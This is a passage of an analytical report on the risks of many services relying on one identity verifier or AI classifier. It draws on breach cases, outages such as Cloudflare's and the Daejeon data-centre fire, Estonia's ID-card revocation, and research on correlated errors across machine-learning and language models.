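| DigiNotar, 2011 | Use of its signing systems | Posing as Google and other websites | Users of any browser that trusted DigiNotar | Users at about 298,000 internet addresses | DigiNotar found forgeries; a Gmail user found the interception | 32 days from entry to first detection; 25 days of mass interception |
| RSA SecurID, 2011 | Token data, reportedly the seeds | Calculating users' login codes | About 25 million devices shipped | One company confirmed, two more in press reports | RSA found the theft; Lockheed found the later attack | 65 days from disclosure to the attack on Lockheed |
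| Storm-0558, 2023 | A Microsoft signing key | Posing as an email user | Essentially every Exchange Online account | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | State Department | About a month to detection; another 8 days or so to disable the key |
| Okta, 2023 | Support files with session tokens | Continuing a customer's signed-in session | 134 customers whose files the intruder opened | 5 customers | 1Password | 1 day to first report; 18 more to shut the intruder out |
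| Entra ID, 2025 | Nothing known; a researcher found the flaw | Posing as any user, including administrators | Almost every organisation on Entra ID | None detected | The researcher | 3 days from report to fix; age of the flaw not public |

In every case the known victims were a small fraction of those exposed, partly because of what the intruders wanted. Storm-0558 was spying on people who dealt with China policy and had no use for most of the world's mailboxes. A criminal gang or a saboteur with the same key might have behaved differently. The small fraction is therefore a poor measure of how well defences worked, and weak evidence that the earlier model, in which all 100 services fail when their verifier does, is too pessimistic.

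Intruders also have a reason to limit how many organisations they attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation attacked has an independent 5% chance of noticing. An intruder who attacks five of them has a 23% chance of discovery, but one who attacks 22 has a 68% chance, and with 100 targets discovery is almost certain. Real organisations are not independent, since most of Storm-0558's victims in 2023 lacked the same log. Still, the calculation suggests that narrow attacks are the most likely to stay hidden. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 weighed the risk of detection when choosing its targets.

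Some attacks need more than a forged approval, which reduces the number of victims even if nobody detects the forgery. The DigiNotar attacker also had to divert people's traffic to a false site, which helps explain why nearly all the victims were in one country. The attackers who targeted Lockheed first broke into a supplier.

How much work a breach creates depends more on how many organisations it could affect than on how many are attacked. RSA contacted thousands of customers, although only one reported an attack that used the stolen data. Organisations that relied on DigiNotar had to replace their certificates even if no one had forged a certificate in their name.

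### How customers caught intruders

In the Storm-0558 and Okta cases, a customer noticed the breach before the provider did, and an outsider found the Entra ID flaw. DigiNotar detected its own intrusion, but a member of the public discovered the interception. Only RSA found the original theft without help. Similarly, Coviello cites a 2011 Verizon study of data breaches in which victims learned of the breach from a third party, such as a customer or the police, in 86% of cases.

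Customers have an advantage because they can see what happens after sign-in. At Lockheed and the State Department, staff caught intruders with apparently valid credentials by noticing unusual behaviour. Chrome checked the certificate against separate information about which ones Google used. Neither method required the provider to admit or even know that it had a problem.

One alert customer can also protect a shared provider's other customers, but only if the provider acts on the warning. The State Department's report led Microsoft to find 21 more affected organisations, and a forum post helped end an attack on users at hundreds of thousands of IP addresses. Okta, however, took 18 days to shut out the intruder after 1Password's first report, mostly because its staff were looking in the wrong place.

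The organisations that caught intruders were also unusually capable. They include Google, a defence contractor, a foreign ministry and several security companies. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, few organisations analysed the mailbox log in detail, and smaller ones would find it difficult. A budgeting website that buys its login system to avoid hiring security staff is unlikely to write a custom alert like Big Yellow Taxi.

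### How these cases came to be known

A list of famous breaches includes only those that somebody detected and made public. Small attacks are especially likely to be missing, and some of the listed cases probably had more victims than anyone found. The State Department detected the 2023 intrusion through a premium log that most victims did not have, so a similar operation that avoided the department might have lasted much longer.

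A breach is also more likely to become famous if it could have reached many people. Governments commission long investigations when an intruder could have read almost anyone's email, but rarely when a small provider loses a key that works for ten customers. The list therefore exaggerates the typical gap between possible and actual reach. It probably also exaggerates how often customers notice a breach before the provider does, because a provider that stops an intruder before any customer is harmed has little reason to publish a report.

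The cases are not fully independent either. Google linked the group behind the RSA theft to at least one entity connected to Storm-0558. Investigators found a signature on a DigiNotar server that had also appeared after the March 2011 breach of Comodo, another certificate company. A few persistent groups that specialise in identity systems may be responsible for many of the recorded cases.

For these reasons, the list can't provide the annual failure rate needed for the earlier model. Calculating that rate would require a count of all providers that could have suffered such a breach, including those that went years without one.

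### Whether AI speeds up such intrusions

None of the four intrusions needed generative AI, and the investigators don't attribute any step to it. The two in 2011 happened long before such tools were available. The Okta attacker probably got in through a saved password, and the method of the Microsoft theft is still unknown. These cases therefore provide no direct evidence that AI speeds up attacks on identity providers, but they show where it could save an attacker time.

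DigiNotar's intruder took 23 days to get from the outer network to a first forged certificate. Most of that work was exploring an unfamiliar network and learning specialised software, which an AI agent might do faster. AI would have had much less time to save at Okta, where a customer reported suspicious activity within a day of the intruder's arrival and the attempt on BeyondTrust came within half an hour of that company's upload. AI might make more difference in finding flaws like the one in Entra ID, which the researcher discovered by testing small variations to see which the system accepted. Software can repeat such tests many times.

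Defenders could use the same tools to read logs that few organisations now have the staff to examine, or to spot the type of log entry that Okta overlooked for two weeks. The tools would not help with the Commerce Department's missing records, because nobody kept those logs.

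## Outages, mass revocation and wrongful refusals

A shared verifier can also harm honest people by shutting them out. After a fire at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025, people could not use their resident registration cards to open bank accounts online, although nothing was wrong with the cards. Authorities sometimes shut people out deliberately by cancelling a flawed credential. An ordinary check can also wrongly refuse one person at every service that uses it.

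### Admitting everyone or no one

A service whose verifier stops responding can let people through unchecked or turn everyone away. Engineers call these choices "failing open" and "failing closed".

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank during an outage, and 1% of them are impostors who would each cost it $2,000. Admitting everyone would cost the bank $200,000. If it refuses everyone, it loses some business, and 9,900 honest applicants lose time and perhaps money they needed. If each of them loses more than about $20, refusing does more harm overall. The bank will probably refuse them anyway, because it would have to cover the fraud but not the applicants' losses from the delay.

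Those figures are invented, and the share of impostors would rise above 1% once criminals learned that the bank had dropped its check. At 10%, admitting everyone would be the better choice only if refusal cost honest applicants more than about $222 each. Their losses also depend on how long the outage lasts. Few people suffer much from waiting an hour for a bank account, but someone who waits a month could lose a job or a flat.

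The choice is narrower for sign-ins, because an email provider that admitted everyone would open each mailbox to anyone who knew its address. Identity proofing is more flexible, since a bank can open a new account with low limits and finish the check later.

### Google's sign-in outage

On December 14, 2020, an automated system at Google wrongly cut the capacity allotted to the company's user account database. Google could no longer confirm who was making a request, so it returned errors. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* puts the outage at 47 minutes and lists Gmail, Calendar, YouTube and Meet among the affected services. Fortune (2020) reports that Gmail was down for about two hours for some users. It also quotes someone who had to turn on bedside lights by hand because Google's home devices had stopped working.

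The outage also reached companies that did not use Google to sign in their customers. GitLab, which hosts software projects, kept files in Google's cloud storage, and Google had to authenticate its requests for them. Google estimated that the outage affected about 15% of all storage requests, but nearly all of GitLab's requests were of the type vulnerable to it. GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020) records that the company had 52 minutes of disruption and no fallback plan. GitLab's engineers could not file a support request because Google's ticket system required them to sign in.

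Verifiers can have the same hidden dependence. In June 2025 another faulty quota update disrupted Google's cloud for three hours, according to a notice reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025). Persona's *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025) lists the identity company's verification service among those affected. A bank with a backup verifier could have lost both if the backup also ran on Google's cloud.

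### Microsoft's missing key

Microsoft's outage of March 15, 2021, was in effect an accidental revocation. Azure Active Directory, the business login system now called Entra ID, had an automated process that removed old signing keys. Staff had marked one key to be kept for a migration, but a bug made the process ignore the mark. The process removed the key from the published list at 19:00 UTC, according to Microsoft's preliminary analysis, which Turscak (2021) posted in *Notification*. As services fetched the new list, they stopped accepting assertions signed with that key.

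Teams, Office, Xbox Live and many other companies' applications depended on the system. Engineers restored the list after about two hours, but services store their own copies and refresh them at different speeds. The last affected Microsoft services recovered more than 14 hours after the outage began. A deliberate revocation would spread just as unevenly, so some services would keep accepting a stolen key after its owner had cancelled it.

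Microsoft was already introducing a backup login system, but it did not help because services still checked the assertions it issued against the faulty list. Microsoft had also begun adding safeguards after a related outage in September 2020. The first phase covered adding keys, but the phase that covered removing them was not due until mid-2021.

According to Microsoft, the backup system now renews existing sessions, which account for more than 90% of authentications, but refuses new ones. It renews a session only if the user has signed in to the same application on the same device within the past three days.

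During an outage, the backup can't recheck some facts, such as whether an employee still holds a particular role. By default it relies on information from the start of the session, so someone who changed jobs that morning might keep access she should have lost. A customer can choose to block such sessions instead, but then a rule meant only for administrators blocks everyone if the system can't tell who is an administrator. Microsoft also warns that the backup can't recheck whether certificates have been revoked. Keeping people signed in therefore makes it harder to shut out an intruder, unless someone explicitly cancels the intruder's session.

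### The fire in Daejeon

The South Korean fire began while the National Information Resources Service was moving lithium-ion batteries out of its computer rooms in Daejeon, because a 2022 fire at a private data centre had shown the danger of keeping them there. State auditors found that unregistered subcontractors had started dismantling the battery racks without fully cutting the power, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). Five months before the fire, the centre had turned down a fire inspection, saying that its server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

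The fire destroyed one computer room, but the centre shut down all 709 government systems it housed. The last came back after 95 days, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a review by South Korea's national committee on AI strategy. Officials say the identity-check system that phone companies use was working again much sooner, by September 29, three days after the fire.

Banks mostly refused the affected card and accepted others. The Korea Times' *Gov't data disruptions hit Korea's financial services ahead of Chuseok holiday* (2025) describes tellers checking resident cards one at a time through a government phone line, while customers could no longer use those cards to open accounts online. They could still use passports, physical driving licences, and mobile IDs issued before the fire. A banking official said the overall inconvenience was limited. Banks without branches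 had the most trouble, since they couldn't send customers to a counter.

Phone companies were more willing to accept customers without full identity checks. Park Jeong-hun, a member of parliament, claimed that the companies had registered more than 150,000 lines without identity checks between September 27 and 30. Officials disputed this. A telecom official quoted in IANS's *S. Korean gov't denies possibility of opening mobile phone accounts without ID* said some customers had received simplified checks at first, but companies had later verified most of them as legitimate. According to Mobile ID World's *South Korea Denies ID Verification Lapses Following National Database Fire*, shops still inspected ID cards but could not check them against the government database.

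The two sides may partly be describing the same registrations, since a clerk can look at a card without being able to tell whether it matches a government record. A later check can cancel a fraudulent line, but a criminal may already have used it to scam people who had no say in how the phone company handled the outage.

The government also reduced the harm of being shut out. It extended deadlines for taxes and paperwork, and accepted some applications in person or by post (*Asia Business Daily*, "96 Systems Completely Destroyed"). The financial regulator said it would consider protecting banks from penalties if they took active steps to help customers. These measures are useful because they don't require anyone to guess who is honest.

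The technical fallbacks were much weaker. None of the centre's systems had a duplicate running live at another site. In March 2024 an agency asked for a backup for a top-priority system, but the centre replied that it could not build one until it had settled its policy. The centre also had no target recovery times, so after the fire it began with the most badly damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Twelve of the 58 top-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore.

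The centre put the damage at 59.7 billion won ($44.4 million), but a study for the auditors, which included social costs, put it at 351.1 billion won. Live duplicates are expensive even compared with that damage. The government's 2026 plan allots 212 billion won to duplicating 13 systems, or about 16 billion won each. Copying the data of another 121 systems, for a slower recovery, costs about 0.8 billion won each. The 13 may be unusually large systems, which would exaggerate the gap, but the difference in cost helps explain why the plan reserves live duplicates for the most critical services.

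### Estonia's identity cards

When a credential is flawed, an authority can choose when to shut people out, which it usually can't do in an outage. Estonia faced that decision in 2017. Its identity cards contain chips with private keys, which people use to log in to banks and government services and to sign legally binding documents.

Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that chips from the manufacturer Infineon generated weak RSA keys. The number n in an RSA public key is the product of two secret prime numbers, as 33 is the product of 3 and 11. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. Infineon's software used a shortcut to generate primes quickly, but the primes all fitted a pattern, which left an attacker far fewer possibilities to search. The attacker needed only the public key and could find the primes without having the card. The researchers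 estimated that breaking a key of the size Estonia used would cost roughly $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing.

They warned Estonia at the end of August. On September 5 the government announced that the flaw affected about 750,000 cards, in a country of some 1.3 million people, but it kept them valid. It knew of no attack on an Estonian card, and breaking each card would be expensive. It also had no replacement ready, doctors were using the cards to write prescriptions, and online voting in local elections was a month away. The state closed its public directory of the cards' public keys to make it harder for an attacker to find a target's key.

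Estonia suspended the electronic functions of about 760,000 cards on November 3, after the researchers had published details of the attack. It had already begun offering a software update that gave existing cards new keys based on a different mathematical method. People could install it at home with a card reader or visit an office. The update system struggled with demand at first, and the authorities gave priority to doctors and other heavy users. Nearly half a million holders had updated their cards when the programme ended in March 2018.

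Alternative credentials also limited the harm. Mobile-ID, which stores its keys on a phone's SIM card, and Smart-ID, a phone app, did not have the flaw, so people who already used either could still sign in. The suspended cards remained valid as printed identity documents.

Estonia's delay of almost two months in suspending the cards appears to have worked, since nobody has publicly reported a case of misuse. This is limited evidence, because a signature made with a calculated key is identical to the owner's. But an immediate suspension would have left many people with no way to sign in until the update was ready. The cost of an attack also gave Estonia some time. At $20,000 a card, breaking all 760,000 would have cost about $15 billion, so the likely danger was an attack on a few valuable targets.

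### Why authorities delay revocation

The more services depend on a credential, the more it costs to revoke. Suppose that each day a flawed card stays valid, there is a 1% chance of an attack that would do $5 million of damage, an expected loss of $50,000 a day. Revoking the card before a replacement is ready costs each holder $20. With 10,000 holders, revocation costs as much as four days of waiting. With 760,000, it costs as much as 304 days, so an authority could justify waiting ten months for a replacement.

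This assumes that an attack does the same damage however many people hold the card, which is plausible if the attacker is a spy who wants a few particular mailboxes. If the damage grew in proportion to the number of holders, as it might if one stolen key opened every account, having more holders would be no extra reason to wait.

Authorities also have a self-interested reason to delay revoking a credential. Everyone who can't sign in the next morning will know whom to blame, but if the authority waits and someone forges a signature, the victim may never find out. An outage had led Microsoft to stop replacing the kind of key that Storm-0558 later used. Browser makers did cut off DigiNotar completely, but its customers could buy certificates from other companies, whereas Estonia's citizens could not get a new card from another state.

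A replacement that people can install at home therefore makes early revocation easier to justify. So does a second credential they already have, if the services they need accept it and it doesn't share the flaw.

### Refused by every service

A false refusal can exclude a person as completely as an outage, but nobody else notices. Suppose three banks each refuse 2% of honest applicants. If their checks are independent, all three will refuse only eight honest applicants in a million. If they share one check that always gives the same person the same answer, all three will refuse 20,000 in a million. Bommasani and colleagues have studied this pattern of repeated rejection in algorithms more generally.

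Many refusals have temporary causes, such as bad light, and disappear on a second attempt, but a disability persists. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, studied how blind and low-vision people deal with identity checks for American government services. They searched Reddit forums about benefits, disability and money, and selected 219 posts from 1,091 results. They also interviewed people recruited through mailing lists. The study describes 16 participants, 11 of them totally blind, although its table of interview themes counts only 13.

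One participant could not get into a Social Security account because the automated quality check rejected every photo of an identity card. The system gave no error message that a blind user could follow and offered no other way to get in. Another participant held the camera at elbow height to steady it, then ran each photo through text-recognition software to make sure it showed the correct side of the card. Several people got stuck in a loop because leaving the page to fetch an emailed code ended the session, and starting again produced a new code.

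Some workarounds also made the participants less secure. At a Social Security office, one participant had to bring a friend to read the screen and then had to say her Social Security number aloud in front of strangers. Oommen and Sharma argue that a check which is safe for sighted users may be unsafe for people who must give someone else their details to complete it.

The study gives good evidence of how these failures happen, but it doesn't measure how often. It has no refusal rates and no sighted comparison group, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to post or volunteer. The Reddit results also depend on the search terms. Fraud and impersonation was the largest category, with 91 posts, but several searches contained the word "fraud". Another 52 posts described login failures, which sighted people have too.

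Using several verifiers would not help much if they all required a well-framed photograph. One participant found Apple's Face ID easier than ID.me's face check because it guided them with sound and vibration. Another had passed a different company's check by showing documents to a trained employee on a video call. These examples suggest that changing the method or improving the guidance matters more than changing the supplier.

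### Stricter checks against generated faces

Better fakes pressure verifiers to demand stronger evidence from everyone. Suppose a liveness check scores selfies from 0 to 100. Honest users average 80, fakes average 30, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A pass mark of 53 lets through about 1% of fakes. If improved generators raise the fakes' average to 45, the same mark lets through 21%. To get back to 1%, the verifier must raise the mark to 68.

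| Invented example | Pass mark 53, older fakes | Pass mark 68, better fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted | 1% | 1% |
| Honest users refused, average score 80 | 0.3% | 12% |
| Honest users refused, average score 70 | 4% | 42% |

The last row represents people whose photos tend to score lower, perhaps because they can't see whether their face is in the frame. The verifier refuses more than two-fifths of them at the stricter mark, while its success rate against fakes looks unchanged. If they make up only a small share of customers, their refusals will barely raise the overall refusal rate.

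A verifier could avoid this tradeoff by retraining the model or adding evidence from the device to separate real selfies from fakes again without a higher pass mark. But verifiers learn less from their false refusals than from their false acceptances. A false acceptance may eventually lead to an unpaid loan that the bank reports, while an honest person who gives up after three attempts leaves a record much like that of an impostor who failed.

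A refusal does more harm when people have fewer other ways to prove their identity. In early 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that it would end identity checks by phone for many services, leaving people to verify themselves online or visit an office. After protests, it exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare. Oommen and Sharma cite an estimate that in 35 states, more than 10% of older people live over 45 miles from the nearest office.

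South Korea introduced face checks for new phone lines in July 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Facial Recognition Required for Mobile Registration to Block Illegal Phones* reports that customers who fail or decline the check can instead use a mobile ID or a resident registration document issued that day. These alternatives protect people whom the face check wrongly refuses. They may be less useful in another data-centre fire, since the government issues both and the 2025 fire temporarily disabled mobile IDs.

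## One AI classifier or model provider behind many services

Services also share AI systems that assess things other than identity. A newspaper may send readers' comments to an outside model that scores them for abuse, and an online shop may rely on a network company to tell human visitors from bots. Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for other organisations' websites, serves 7.6 billion "challenges" (tests meant to stop bots) a day. Social platforms use detectors to flag generated images and recordings, employers use language models to sort applications, and AI developers use one model to grade another's answers. Each of these AI systems does a verifier's job, because someone else acts on its judgement.

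### Three kinds of sharing

Many services can send their requests to the same running system, as Cloudflare's customers do. They can also run their own copies of one model. BERT, a language model anyone can download, was downloaded 24 million times in one month of 2022 (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, *Picking on the Same Person*, 2022), though one organisation may account for many of these downloads. Or services can use different models that tend to make the same mistakes.

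| What the services share | Does an outage stop them all? | Does one flaw affect them all? | Who repairs it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One running system | Yes | Usually | The provider, once |
| Copies of one model | No | Usually, unless operators have changed their copies | Each operator |
| Different models with similar errors | No | Only on the cases they all get wrong | Each developer separately |

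A bank can tell from its contracts that it uses the same running system as other banks. It can learn of a shared model only if its suppliers disclose which models they use, and it can find similar errors only by testing.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, points out that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education. A fault in one model can therefore spread to everything built on it. Separately developed models may also process information in similar ways and share weaknesses. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), UK financial authorities have raised the same concern about banks' AI suppliers. These accounts explain how such a failure could happen but do not estimate how often it will. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little research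 on predicting or preventing single points of failure in AI.

### A fault in Cloudflare's bot scoring

On November 18, 2025, a fault in Cloudflare's bot-scoring system caused many of its customers' websites to show error pages for about three hours. The system includes a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to be automated, and customers use the scores to decide which visitors to block. According to Cloudflare's own account (2025), the model relies on a file listing the traits, called features, that it examines. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network to respond quickly to new kinds of bot.

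At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that built the file began to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software allowed up to 200. The faulty file exceeded that limit and crashed the software that handles customers' traffic.

The effect depended on which version of that software a customer used. Customers on the newer version got error pages. On the older version, websites stayed up, but every visitor received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people. Sites on the older version that did not use the scores were unaffected.

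At first only part of the database produced faulty files, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down by coincidence, and some engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare ended most of the disruption at 14:30 by restoring an earlier copy of the file.

Meanwhile, most customers could not sign in to Cloudflare's control panel to change their settings, because its login page used the company's own bot test, which had failed. Some organisations may have routed their traffic around Cloudflare, which would also have removed its filtering. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for those organisations to ask afterwards, including who had approved any emergency changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent.

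An ordinary database error caused the outage, not a bad judgement by the model. The outage is therefore strong evidence about the danger of sharing one running system, but almost no evidence about whether AI classifiers make dangerous mistakes. Cloudflare needed a fast route to every machine to keep up with new bots, and this made the fault worse because the bad file spread by that route. The repair later went out the same way. Cloudflare had another outage on December 5, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes.

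### The closure of Perspective

A provider can also withdraw a shared classifier deliberately. Perspective, run by Google's Jigsaw unit, scores online comments for abuse and other qualities that might drive people out of a conversation. It will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw accepted requests for new access until February 2026 and is not directly helping users move to a replacement. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

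Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that Perspective has had more than 1,000 partners since 2017, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and almost two billion uses a day. The partner count is cumulative, so it doesn't show how many still depended on Perspective when Jigsaw announced its closure.

Some services that used Perspective had cut the staff they would need without it. In an older press release from Jigsaw, the Portuguese publisher Cofina reported that Perspective had reduced its need for human moderation by 60%. If Cofina had still relied on Perspective when the tool closed, it would have had to find another classifier, rehire moderators or accept fewer comments.

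Discourse, which makes forum software, recommends that its customers replace Perspective with a general-purpose language model. One forum operator in the same discussion had found a version of Google's Gemini inadequate, and another participant suggested trying a newer version. A forum that switches to a general-purpose model still depends on a shared classifier, possibly from the same company. But these models are easier to replace than Perspective, because several companies sell them and a forum can give any of them its instructions in plain language.

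Researchers also used Perspective as a measuring tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, 2026) draws lessons from its closure for studies of language and online behaviour and for tests of AI models. A researcher who used Perspective's scores to compare abuse on two platforms in 2024 and repeated the comparison with a different classifier in 2027 could get a different result even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

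### A more accurate algorithm with worse results

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended and is more accurate than what it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple model of hiring in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked person still available.

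Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth $100,000, $10,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. Each firm can use a human evaluator or the same algorithm as the other firm. Both kinds of evaluator usually rank the candidates correctly, but humans put the best candidate last 20% of the time and the algorithm does so 10% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they both miss the best candidate 10% of the time. If they use separate human evaluators who err independently, they both miss her only when both evaluators are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. The combined value of the two hires averages $100,000 with the algorithm and $106,000 with human evaluators.

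Neither firm has a reason to go back to human evaluation, as its average return shows:

| | Other firm uses a human evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses a human evaluator | $53,000 | $49,500 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | $58,500 | $50,000 |

Each firm earns more with the algorithm, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose it and earn $50,000 each, although they would each earn $53,000 if both used human evaluators.

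Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must be better on average than its second choice. A firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though it leaves them worse off in total. Not every more accurate algorithm has this effect, and a nearly perfect one would leave them better off.

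The conditions hold in some standard statistical models of ranking but not in all. In the Plackett–Luce model, sharing makes no difference. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are modest. In one example with three candidates and normally distributed errors, sharing reduced the total value by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average return fell from about 0.552 to 0.551.

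Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later showed in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the loss is limited in a more general version of the model. Firms that each choose in their own interest still get at least half of the best achievable total. This assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If the second assumption fails badly enough, there is no limit on the loss.

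The theorem is a poor guide to identity checks because it assumes that firms compete for people. Only one firm can hire a given candidate, whereas two banks can both open accounts for the same person. In hiring, a second opinion is valuable because it can find a good candidate whom the first firm overlooked. The simpler point that independent evaluators are less likely to all overlook the same person still applies to identity checks.

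### Rejected by every system

To measure how often people fail everywhere, Bommasani and colleagues proposed dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the earlier example of three banks, sharing one check raised the number of honest applicants refused by all three from eight in a million to 20,000 in a million, a ratio of 2,500.

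The measure is useful because accuracy figures may not reveal the problem. In one set of experiments, Bommasani and colleagues trained several simple models on German credit records and US census data. Some groups of models learned from the same records, and others from separate samples of the same data. The average error rates were nearly identical, but the models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often. The pattern was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups could miss it.

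Results for sharing a large model were mixed, but classifiers built on the same model don't necessarily reject the same people. When the researchers adapted a general image model to two tasks, the resulting classifiers failed the same people less often than classifiers built from scratch. The researchers suggest that broader training kept the adapted models from learning quirks of one small dataset. The method of adaptation also affected the results.

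*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken, at least for hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not employers share an algorithm, though the algorithm affects which ten. Separate algorithms can also exclude people, since someone whom every employer ranks second can end up with no job. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem, so he isn't hostile to the idea.

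Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that the argument changes if each firm accepts everyone who scores above a fixed mark, because separate algorithms then let more people through somewhere. They consider this unrealistic for hiring because it implies that using more algorithms creates more jobs. But most verification works this way. A bank can accept every applicant who passes, and a website doesn't have to turn one reader away to admit another. So although the argument defends shared hiring algorithms, it does little to defend shared face checks.

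*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM on 11 datasets of text, speech and faces, with three vendors for each task. On one set of spoken commands, the three services made errors on 22%, 26% and 47% of recordings. If those errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

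Toups and colleagues followed the services from 2020 to 2022 and found that improvements mostly helped people who already had an alternative. When a service improved, on average only 10% of the errors it corrected were on cases that both competitors also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of its earlier errors. Amazon's text service corrected 303 errors on one dataset, and in each case at least one competitor had already been right. Those services are now old and none of the tasks was an identity check, but the result is a reason not to assume that a vendor's rising accuracy will help the people whom every vendor refuses.

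### Similar mistakes in different language models

A service might choose a model from a different company to avoid shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions and another with 71 models answering 14,042. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

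Two accurate models will often agree because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

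Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

These similarities affect models that judge other models, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the right answer as incorrect.

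Using the hiring data, the researchers simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked interviewees at random, 0.3% would have had none. Some of the 20% were probably unsuitable, so this isn't a rate of wrongful rejection. The simulations also showed a benefit from sharing a model when each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred if all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

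#### The choice of baseline

Whether 60% agreement is surprisingly high depends on how often independent models would agree. The one-third baseline assumes that the three wrong answers are equally likely. If one of them instead accounted for 75% of each model's mistakes and the others for 12.5% each, two independent models would agree on about 59% of the questions they both got wrong.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this kind of explanation on the same leaderboards. They used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty. They treated every possible answer as a separate item to allow for tempting wrong answers as well. Once they accounted for difficulty, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers, so he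 is partly revising his own earlier result.

The revised estimate is also flawed because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' answers. If all the models share a weakness, the method will rate the affected questions as difficult and treat the shared errors as expected. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which seemed hardly correlated even though they probably have much in common. As the researchers added models from other companies, the estimated correlation among OpenAI's models rose. Jo and colleagues conclude that the leaderboard data can't show whether the models are alike or the questions are hard.

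A bank that wants a backup document checker still needs to know how often both checkers will fail together, whatever the cause. Suppose two checkers each miss 1% of ordinary forgeries and 50% of very good ones, and one forgery in ten is very good. Each misses 5.9% overall. If their errors were independent across all forgeries, both would miss the same forgery about 0.35% of the time. If their errors are independent only within each group, both miss it about 2.5% of the time. The bank loses the same money whether the checkers share a blind spot or the forgeries are exceptionally good, but the cause affects what it should do next. A checker built differently might help with a shared blind spot, but if the photograph doesn't contain enough information, the bank needs a different kind of evidence.

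#### Forecasting errors

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for shared errors in a task closer to real judgement. Spiro asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" outcome on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match, and Spiro describes the three as a "single oracle with noise".

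That number is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, from the model's forecast. Because the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast, the errors are correlated even when the forecasts are not. For example, if half of all questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters who know nothing guess independently, typically about ten percentage points above or below 50%, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96.

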